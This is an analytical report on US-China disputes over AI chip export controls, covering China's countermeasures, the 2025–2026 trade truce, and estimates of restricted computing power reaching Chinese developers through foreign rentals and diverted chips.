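China made its broadest argument in May 2025, after BIS warned companies around the world about using Huawei's Ascend chips. On May 21, MOFCOM accused the US of depriving other countries of the right to develop advanced chips and AI. The BIS warning was especially provocative because it targeted the alternative that earlier US controls had pushed China to develop. China could not buy the best American chips, and foreigners faced legal risk if they used Chinese ones, so it had few ways left to build an AI industry that sells abroad.

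China also aims this argument at other countries that import their chips. In October 2023, the day after BIS tightened its first chip rule, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Most developing countries face no such limits on buying American chips, but some need licenses, and the rules for them can change at short notice.

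In its May 2025 statement, MOFCOM also warned that any person or organization that carried out the US measures, or helped to, might be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. Under that law, the government can freeze assets, refuse visas and ban business with Chinese companies, and a Chinese company can sue for its losses. A data center operator that does business in China therefore takes a risk if it refuses to use Ascend chips because of the US guidance. In practice, it can usually avoid the problem by giving another reason for refusing, such as price.

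MOFCOM has since used similar language about limits on Chinese models. In July 2026 it accused American officials of "AI hegemony" for threatening sanctions over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). In October MOFCOM objected when the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

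China first challenged the chip limits through international law, filing a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022 against the first general chip rule. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle national security questions, and the case never went beyond consultations. Even a Chinese victory would have achieved little, because the WTO's appeals body has had no judges since 2020 and the losing country can block a ruling by appealing to it.

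### The countermeasures

Beijing often gives another legal reason for its measures, so it is not always clear which US act a measure responds to. The table lists the official reason where there is one, and otherwise the US act that came shortly before.

| Chinese measure | Date | US act it answered or followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security ruling against Micron's memory chips | May 2023 | October 2022 chip rule (no official link) | Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying them |
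| Export licenses for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | US, Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking equipment (no official link) | Exports continued under license |
| Ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | December 3, 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and equipment, December 2 | Suspended since November 2025, now until January 27, 2027 |
| Antitrust case against Nvidia | December 9, 2024 | The same limits (no official link) | Preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025 |
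| Export licenses for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 4, 2025 | New US tariffs | Shortages abroad, then trade talks |
| Pressure not to buy the H20 | From July 2025 | Renewed US approval of sales | Very few sales |
| Wider rare-earth controls, including on foreign-made goods | October 9, 2025 | Extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries | Both sides suspended their measures |
| Ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centers | Reported November 2025 | None in particular | Reserves these projects for Chinese chips |
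| Limits on H200 imports | From January 2026 | US decision to allow sales | About 40,000 chips in mainland China by November |
| Tighter drone exports, sanctions on six US entities and other steps | August 5, 2026 | Restrictions by the US communications regulator and others | In force at once |
| Export controls on AI models and related technology | Under discussion in July 2026 | No single act | Reports of plans only |

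MOFCOM's August 2026 package was a response to repeated restrictions by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, on Chinese routers, drones and other products, not to chip rules. The ministry began reviewing every export of drones and drone technology to the US case by case, and banned six US entities from doing business in China over their role in sanctions related to Xinjiang. China also opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). The ministry called these steps "overall restrained". They show that China was willing to retaliate during the truce when the costs to its own economy were small.

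### Minerals and rare earths

China's strongest leverage is in minerals, because it dominates their production or refining. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Manufacturers use gallium in radar chips and power electronics, germanium in night-vision equipment and fiber optics, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. AI processors are mostly silicon and need very little of these minerals, so the ban hurt American electronics and defense companies but did not stop TSMC from making Nvidia's chips.

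MOFCOM issued the ban as Announcement No. 46 of 2024, one day after the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory. The first clause forbids exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to US military users or for military purposes. The second bars exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle" and requires stricter checks on the users of graphite. China has suspended only the second clause. The first remains in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026), so an American weapons maker still cannot legally buy Chinese gallium.

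Like the US chip controls, the minerals ban was evaded. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tons of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined. Thailand and Mexico mine little antimony, so much of it was probably Chinese. The ban also applied to people in other countries who passed Chinese minerals on to American buyers, but Chinese officials had as much trouble tracking shipments through third countries as American officials have tracking chips.

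Rare earths gave China more leverage. These are 17 metals, some of which are used to make magnets strong enough for small electric motors. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. By May its magnet exports had fallen to about a quarter of their level a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it ran short of magnets. Such shortages put pressure on Washington within weeks because they affect voters sooner than a shortage of gallium does.

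On October 9, 2025, China went much further and copied a feature of the US chip rules. Under one new measure, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese license to export certain goods made outside China, such as magnets, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. MOFCOM would have decided case by case whether to license exports for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. A Dutch maker of chipmaking machines might have needed Beijing's permission to supply a customer in Taiwan.

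The measure fit MOFCOM's own definition of long-arm jurisdiction. The ministry described it as a legitimate control on military uses and promised licenses for civilian ones. BIS gives much the same reasons for its chip rules. Both governments claim the right to decide how companies in other countries use goods that depend on their technology or materials, and each objects when the other does so.

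### The cases against American chip companies

Micron was the first American chip company hurt by China's countermeasures. In May 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, ruled that Micron's memory chips posed serious security risks and ordered operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The regulator did not publish its technical evidence. The decision did little harm to Chinese buyers because South Korean and Chinese companies could supply similar memory.

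The Chinese government moved more slowly against Nvidia, whose chips are harder to replace. In December 2024 the State Administration for Market Regulation began investigating whether Nvidia had broken the conditions China set for approving its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of network equipment. Nvidia had promised to keep supplying its processors to China on fair and non-discriminatory terms. US export controls have since barred it from selling its best processors there, so China could in effect punish Nvidia for obeying American law.

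On September 15, 2025, during US-China talks in Madrid, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the country's antitrust law. A fine could reach 10% of a year's sales. If the regulator counted only Nvidia's Chinese revenue of about $17 billion, the maximum would be about $1.7 billion, less than a week of Nvidia's worldwide sales at the time. The case was therefore more useful as a threat in negotiations than as a punishment. After the truce that autumn, the White House said China would end its investigations of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain.

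Two days before that finding, MOFCOM had opened an "anti-discrimination investigation" into US chip policy from 2018 onward. Such an investigation can lead to duties or other measures against American goods without a WTO ruling. The timing, just before the Madrid talks, suggests that MOFCOM also wanted something to concede in the negotiations.

### Why China limits purchases of American chips

China opposes US limits on chip sales, but it has also repeatedly discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips the US allows. After the US again approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, the Foreign Ministry only restated its opposition to politicizing trade and technology, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor", a hidden way for outsiders to track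 the chip or switch it off. Nvidia denied that it did. In August, officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter ending in October.

China also restricted purchases of other Nvidia chips. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told large technology companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, according to the Financial Times. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had barred the H200. China later admitted some H200s under case-by-case licenses, so a buyer now needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments. By November, mainland China had received H200s equal to less than 5% of the H200s and comparable AMD chips that BIS had approved by May, in large part because of Beijing's limits.

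The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200 chips by January 2026, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. IFP estimates that the orders would have provided about as much computing power as one AI developer the size of OpenAI has.

The government probably adopted the policy mainly to create demand for Chinese chips, which are harder to sell while companies can get Nvidia's. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had required new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. According to the Financial Times, some local governments also cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese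 chips.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese negotiators had asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory. This suggests that Beijing cared more about building its own industry than about buying the H20, because imported memory helps China make its own chips, while buying finished Nvidia processors delays the switch to them. China's protests, which concern chipmaking machines and memory as well as processors, are consistent with that priority.

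The Chinese government also has reason to doubt that American chips will remain available. A Chinese company that had planned a data center around the H20 would have had to change its plans twice in about 100 days in 2025. American officials have sometimes made these doubts worse. According to the Financial Times, Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology offended senior officials in Beijing and contributed to the campaign against the H20.

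The security concern is harder to assess. China has published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and a campaign against Nvidia was convenient for Chinese chipmakers. But when the regulator summoned Nvidia, Congress was already considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to locate exported chips. Any government would worry about foreign hardware that reports its location, at least in ministries and military sites. That worry does not explain limits on an ordinary shopping company, whose chips are of little interest to spies.

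Refusing chips also improves China's bargaining position. If Washington regards permission to buy H200s as a valuable concession, it will expect minerals or farm purchases in return. By showing little interest, Beijing can offer less in return or ask for something it wants more. Its lack of interest is not very convincing, however, because American officials can read about Chinese companies' orders for the chips.

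The policy is a compromise between officials who want independence from American technology and companies that need good chips immediately. By licensing imports, the government can direct American chips to a few leading AI developers and keep them out of public projects. Renting abroad suited both groups, because ByteDance or Tencent could train on Blackwell chips in Malaysia without filling data centers in China with Nvidia hardware. That may be one reason Beijing protested more strongly against the November 2026 rule than it welcomed the return of the H20.

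### Possible limits on exporting Chinese models

China could put pressure on the United States by stopping Chinese companies from publishing the weights of their best models, which many American start-ups rely on. In July 2026 the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes reported that Beijing seemed to be moving toward limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models (Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*). Two weeks later it reported that the government was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs (Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*).

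China already has a legal basis for controlling exports of model weights. In August 2020, weeks after Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the Chinese government added personalized recommendation to a list of technologies that companies need a license to export. It could add the weights of large models to the same list. Weights already published would remain available, so the limits would affect only new models.

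Using this power would hurt Chinese companies, which win foreign users by publishing their models' weights and otherwise have trouble competing with better-known American companies. In its July statement on distillation, MOFCOM cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had urged Washington not to cut off Chinese open models, an argument it could hardly repeat if Beijing cut them off itself.

### Whether retaliation has changed US policy

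The clearest case is the trade truce of autumn 2025. On September 29, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. The rule brought thousands of Chinese subsidiaries under American controls. China responded on October 9 by widening its rare-earth controls. The next day, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and export controls on "any and all critical software".

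Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed to undo most of this. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from November 10, dropped the threatened measures and halved a 20% tariff imposed over the fentanyl trade. China suspended its October controls for the same period and promised to buy American soybeans. In November it also suspended the minerals ban of December 2024.

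The suspension of the Affiliates Rule showed that China could make the United States withdraw an export control, at least temporarily. The decision is hard to explain without Chinese pressure, because BIS had defended the rule as a way to close a serious loophole, nothing about the subsidiaries had changed in the six weeks before, and the two governments suspended their measures together.

But the Affiliates Rule was not a limit on AI chips. The performance thresholds, the ban on Blackwell sales and the controls on memory and chipmaking machines all stayed in force after the truce. China had imposed its minerals ban in direct response to the memory controls, and it suspended the ban without getting those controls lifted.

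The strongest evidence that China's curbs on magnet exports affected US limits on AI chips is the approval of Nvidia's H20 for sale to China in July 2025. After talks in London that June, China began to release magnets again, and Washington lifted limits on chip-design software that it had imposed in May. When the administration approved the H20, Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." But Nvidia's Jensen Huang had met Trump days earlier, so lobbying may have mattered as much as the magnets.

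Some former US officials objected that the government had traded national security decisions for trade concessions or revenue. *U.S. Export Controls and China*, from the Congressional Research Service, notes their view that this contradicted a US practice of refusing China's attempts to negotiate on such terms. Their concern extends beyond any one chip, because if Beijing expects Washington to bargain over export controls, it has a reason to impose more controls of its own to use in negotiations.

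The link is weaker for the H200, which Trump approved in December 2025. The truce had improved relations, but Beijing was then discouraging purchases of American chips and had not publicly made the H200 a condition for anything. If Beijing mainly wanted to keep Chinese companies off Nvidia chips, it would not have spent much of its leverage on getting them. Nvidia's lobbying and the US government's 25% share are more likely explanations for the approval.

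Retaliation may also have prevented some measures altogether, but this is hard to judge because officials rarely announce the rules they decide against. If Stan's account of the unwritten bargain is right, the threat to mineral supplies delayed new technology limits for about a year. It did not stop the FCC's restrictions during the truce, or BIS's stricter reading of its rule on subsidiaries in May 2026. In November, days before a summit, the administration limited remote access even though China could still restore its minerals ban by letting the suspension lapse.

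China's leverage from mineral exports will probably weaken as buyers find other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. New mines and magnet factories will take years to replace Chinese supplies, but each interruption makes them easier to finance. US limits on chips similarly encourage Chinese buyers to find other suppliers.

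### Shenzhen and the truce after November 2026

The truce was due to end in November 2026. At Trump and Xi's meeting in Washington that September, the two sides extended it by only two months. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this would allow "more time to see what we can do" on the economy. Bessent was satisfied with China's soybean purchases but said China was behind on other farm goods, and US officials said rare-earth deliveries were falling short.

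When the rule on remote access appeared on November 16, MOFCOM asked for talks and promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way". China did not define what insisting would mean or set a deadline, which left it room to wait. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit.

The meeting lasted about an hour and was conspicuously friendly, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge", the two countries would never have a problem. The leaders also discussed farm exports and Iran. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was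 much easier to advance than disputes over AI and chips. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that talks among Trump, Xi and Russia's President Vladimir Putin that day produced a declaration on global security but no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology.

On November 24, a day after the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, MOFCOM extended the suspension of the minerals ban until January 27, 2027, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) announced. The suspension was due to end on November 27, and letting it expire would have been Beijing's easiest way to retaliate, since it required no new announcement. Shortly after the extension, a China Southern Airlines subsidiary agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft, which helped to meet a pledge from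 the leaders' May summit.

Experts interviewed by The Straits Times disagreed about what China meant by the extension. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China had probably already planned it but might have announced it early to reward Trump's support for Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai said Beijing was keeping the dispute over AI from damaging the truce, and retained a "re-escalation switch" if the next US measure went further. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a MOFCOM institute, said China had "many options" but was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted.

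Xi also has reasons at home to avoid a confrontation. A Communist Party congress in 2027 will choose the party's top leaders, and he is widely expected to seek a fourth term while purging senior officials. Tariff relief is probably worth more to China's economy in the short run than the computing power at stake, some of which Chinese companies may still be able to rent under US licenses.

China had announced no countermeasure against the November rule by early December. On December 3, when a reporter asked about Huang's appearance in Congress, Mao Ning said only that China's position on US chip controls had not changed, according to 新京报's *外交部：中方对于美国对华出口芯片管制的立场是一贯的* (2026). China could still be applying pressure unannounced, because officials can delay export licenses for magnets without publishing an order, and foreign buyers may not learn whether the delay was political or administrative.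 But American complaints about slow deliveries began before the rule, so they are not evidence of a response to it.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Florida. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer expects to finish an investigation into Chinese industrial overcapacity by the end of the year, and it could lead to new tariffs. Congress may also pass the defense bill with its limits on Blackwell sales and chipmaking equipment. Either the tariffs or the bill could be the further step that Zhao had in mind.

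The tariff relief and China's pause on its October 2025 rare-earth controls expire on January 10, 2027, and the suspension of the minerals ban ends on January 27. Data centers that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17 to get US licenses. So Beijing will probably have to decide whether to extend the truce before it knows how many of those licenses BIS will refuse.

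## How much restricted computing power still reaches Chinese developers

The importance of those licenses depends on how much computing power Chinese developers rent abroad and how much they can get in other ways. The US limits can slow training only if they leave developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have had. Nobody has a complete count, because cloud companies do not have to disclose their Chinese customers, smugglers do not report their sales, and some of the largest Chinese buyers, such as ByteDance, are private companies. Researchers estimate the total from company reports, customs records, court documents and journalism.

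Researchers usually measure the computing power that reaches Chinese developers in H100-equivalents. To convert a chip, they divide its top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.3 and an H20 as 0.15. The unit works better for training than for inference, where the H20 is much more useful than its score suggests. It also leaves out memory, software and breakdowns.

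### The supply by source

The most complete public breakdown is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the analyst Aqib Zakaria published in spring 2026. Zakaria estimated that Chinese developers had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or 14% of the roughly 20 million in the world. The table adds the H200s that have arrived since then, using a November estimate by Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling.

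| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 31% |
| Older American chips, bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| H200s imported under license | 40,000 | none given | 1% |

Rented and diverted chips together make up about half of this supply. Grunewald similarly concludes that they are probably "almost half" of China's computing power. Rhodium Group calculates that ending remote access, smuggling and H200 licenses would raise the American lead in computing power from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. If American computing power stays the same, doubling the lead means halving China's computing power, which is consistent with the other estimates.

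The share is less certain than this agreement suggests. With the other amounts unchanged, it would be 36% if rented and diverted chips were both at the bottom of their ranges, and 69% if both were at the top. All rows except the last describe early 2026, and the amounts have grown since, probably at different rates.

The limits clearly reduce Chinese companies' computing power to some extent. By January 2026, these companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, which would have increased their total computing power by about 70%, but very few of those chips have arrived.

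Zakaria is most confident about the older American chips, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to China. Chinese companies bought about 116,000 H800s and 121,000 A800s while these were legal, and about 1.5 million H20s up to April 2025. The H20s make up nearly half of the category even with each chip weighted at 0.15. The number of A100s that went to China before October 2022 is less certain, since Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide. Zakaria does not subtract chips that have broken down, so the figure is probably somewhat high.

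Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 licensed H200s may be too low. He published it six days before Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for a single quarter. At the price of about $27,000 that Reuters reported in late 2025, that would pay for nearly 90,000 chips, though some of the money may have been for other equipment or for chips still on their way. Even then, licensed imports would be only about 3% of the total. If all 879,868 chips that BIS had approved by May had arrived, they would have matched the total in the Chinese-made row.

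Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of that row. Zakaria took the number of Chinese-made chips from company reports and Epoch AI's estimates, and their speeds from official specifications, which may overstate how well the chips work in practice.

Several other estimates provide a rough check. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated that China's AI services and training runs need 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power. He reached the same figure as Zakaria without having seen it, but he considered his method less precise and warned that both estimates could be wrong.

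China's industry ministry counted 2,185 exaflops of AI computing power in the country at the end of June 2026 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), 177% more than a year earlier, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). If the ministry measures speed on 16-bit numbers, as Chinese statistics usually do, this equals about 2.2 million H100s. That is compatible with Zakaria's figures for chips inside China, which add up to 1.8 million some months earlier.

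Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The figure for China includes Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which excludes smuggled chips, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Smuggling could explain part of the difference, although the two estimates cover different periods.

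### Chips rented in other countries

Renting is probably the largest source, and it is the hardest to measure. Zakaria listed the foreign data centers that Chinese companies are known to use, gave each a range of possible sizes, and added a multiplier for undiscovered ones. A Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and calculated the total each time, gave a median of 1,026,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate depends most on a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle. Zakaria also asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, but none would tell him.

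The estimate could be too high, because some of the clusters may be unfinished or have other customers, or too low, because rentals from small cloud companies leave few public traces. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (Cassia King, 2026) starts instead from the computing power available to rent, about 9 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. Even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60% to China's computing power. A million rented H100-equivalents is therefore plausible, but this is weak evidence that Chinese companies actually rent that many.

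The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. It also found that at least 11 entities linked to the Chinese state had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large-scale training, because data takes time to travel between China and a distant data center. This delay is probably not a serious obstacle, because the chips that constantly exchange data during training are in the same building.

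Before the November 2026 rule, an October report by ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, forecast that the computing power Chinese companies rent remotely would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2027 figure is as high as Zakaria's estimate for all sources combined.

Legal renting also makes some evidence of smuggling hard to interpret. In November 2026, researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). The developers may have used smuggled chips in China, or they may have rented chips lawfully in Malaysia or Japan.

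### Estimates of diverted chips

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is Isabel Juniewicz's *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026). It combines two calculations and puts the total that reached China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about 200,000 more than Zakaria's figure.

One estimate of the computing power smuggled into China starts from known cases. Indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025 describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Juniewicz reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then divided it by the share of smuggling that comes to light. The estimate depends most on this share. If the known cases brought 130,000 H100-equivalents to China and a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, the total is 520,000. If only a tenth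 does, the total is 1.3 million, and if four fifths does, it is about 160,000.

There is little direct evidence for any of these rates. Epoch AI's middle value of about a quarter draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling. The calculation also depends heavily on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for nearly 90% of the documented computing power.

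The other calculation starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell, which it assumed was usually between about 200 and 12,000 a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the calculation based on known cases. The method could easily count too many chips, because sellers have a reason to exaggerate their stock to customers or journalists, and several may offer the same chips.

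Other published estimates are similar, but they are not independent. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Zakaria used that number for 2024, and Juniewicz adapted the paper's model of the Chinese market, so an error in that model would affect all three estimates. The paper gave a very wide range for the smuggled chips' share of the training capacity that China acquired that year, from 1% to 40%, with 10% as the middle value.

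New cases can also change estimates of smuggling. Zakaria estimated that 240,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illegally in 2025, then raised the figure to 312,000 after the Super Micro charges.

Direct searches of shipping documents find far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth a total of $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It considers this figure almost certainly too low because it searched only six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents.

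### Trade records and the 1.5-gigawatt figure

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This fits the estimates from known smuggling cases and doesn't require guessing how much smuggling is detected. But customs records don't show which chips were in the servers.

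Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a much higher estimate, writing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Including its share of the server and cooling, an H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts and a Blackwell chip about 2. So 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s, or 750,000 Blackwell chips with the computing power of 1.7 million H100s. That is around the top of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025, although another year of smuggling would account for some of the difference between the two estimates.

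This many chips would not be hard to accommodate. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centers at more than 24 gigawatts, so the 1.5 gigawatts for these chips would be about 6% of the total. The paper also reports that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

SemiAnalysis bases its figure partly on trade records. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap arises because China's customs service records where a server was made, while Taiwan's records where it is sent. If a company ships a Taiwanese server to Malaysia and then on to China, China counts it as an import from Taiwan and Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The ratio alone is a poor measure of smuggling, because it would also be high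 if Taiwan sent China almost nothing directly and a modest number of ordinary servers arrived through other countries.

Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that such mismatches are normal and that the category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. They rely more on price as evidence. Servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary ones, and the average rose sharply in 2026. They estimate that the suspicious trade was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026.

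Some of the gap between China's recorded imports from Taiwan and Taiwan's recorded exports to China may come from legal trade. The H200s that China has allowed in since August are also expensive and made in Taiwan, but they have to go through the United States for testing. Taiwan would record them as exports to the United States, while China would record them as imports from Taiwan.

At the prices in the Super Micro case, servers that use 1.5 gigawatts would cost nearly $30 billion. The $11 billion from SemiAnalysis and the $3 billion that Juniewicz found for earlier years together cover at most about half of this, so much of the estimate depends on private data that outsiders cannot check. The public records are good evidence that billions of dollars' worth of AI servers reach China through other countries, but they do not establish the full 1.5 gigawatts.

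### The main cases

The largest disputed case concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, but not the other 50,000. Grunewald writes that Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

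Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang has said the company "counted every one". But Nvidia has not published how many it found in the warehouses. A rental company loses a lot of money if it leaves 50,000 chips in storage, although chips sometimes arrive before a data center is ready for them.

Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. It says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). Huang told the Senate that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 because the company had resisted inspections (The News International, *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says*, 2026). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another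 $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cutoff (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026). It may have bought them from server makers instead of Nvidia. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026).

Megaspeed could have broken the law even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia, because its purchases needed licenses if its ultimate parent was Chinese. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and C4ADS found a network of owners who may have ties to China.

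A larger allegation concerns Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive unrelated to Jensen Huang. Two people who know her told The Information that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she claimed. The allegation rests on unnamed sources, and some of these chips may be the same ones Megaspeed bought.

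**Super Micro.** The evidence is stronger for the American server maker Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that about $2.5 billion of servers went to a company in Southeast Asia, which press reports identify as OBON, of Bangkok. According to the indictment, $510 million of these servers reached China in April and May 2025, and most of the rest also ended up there. Grunewald points out that the servers would need more than 100 megawatts of power, while all of Thailand's data centers together have only a few hundred. OBON is therefore unlikely to have wanted them for its own use, but the charges remain unproven.

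Prosecutors unsealed new charges against three people in the case on December 8, according to *Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). According to the Justice Department's announcement, the server maker put a hold on orders from Megaspeed in February 2025, but orders allegedly continued. Epoch AI had treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases. If the two cases involve some of the same servers, its count of known cases is too high.

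The main evidence on Moonshot AI is a set of Chinese financing documents, summarized by Grunewald. According to the documents, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China that are owned by a drone distributor and were sold by part of an internet alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents. Such filings are more credible because companies prepare them for lenders rather than US investigators, although a borrower may overstate what it owns. If the filings are correct, diverted chips have reached one of China's leading developers, but the filings do not show how much of its training Moonshot did on those chips.

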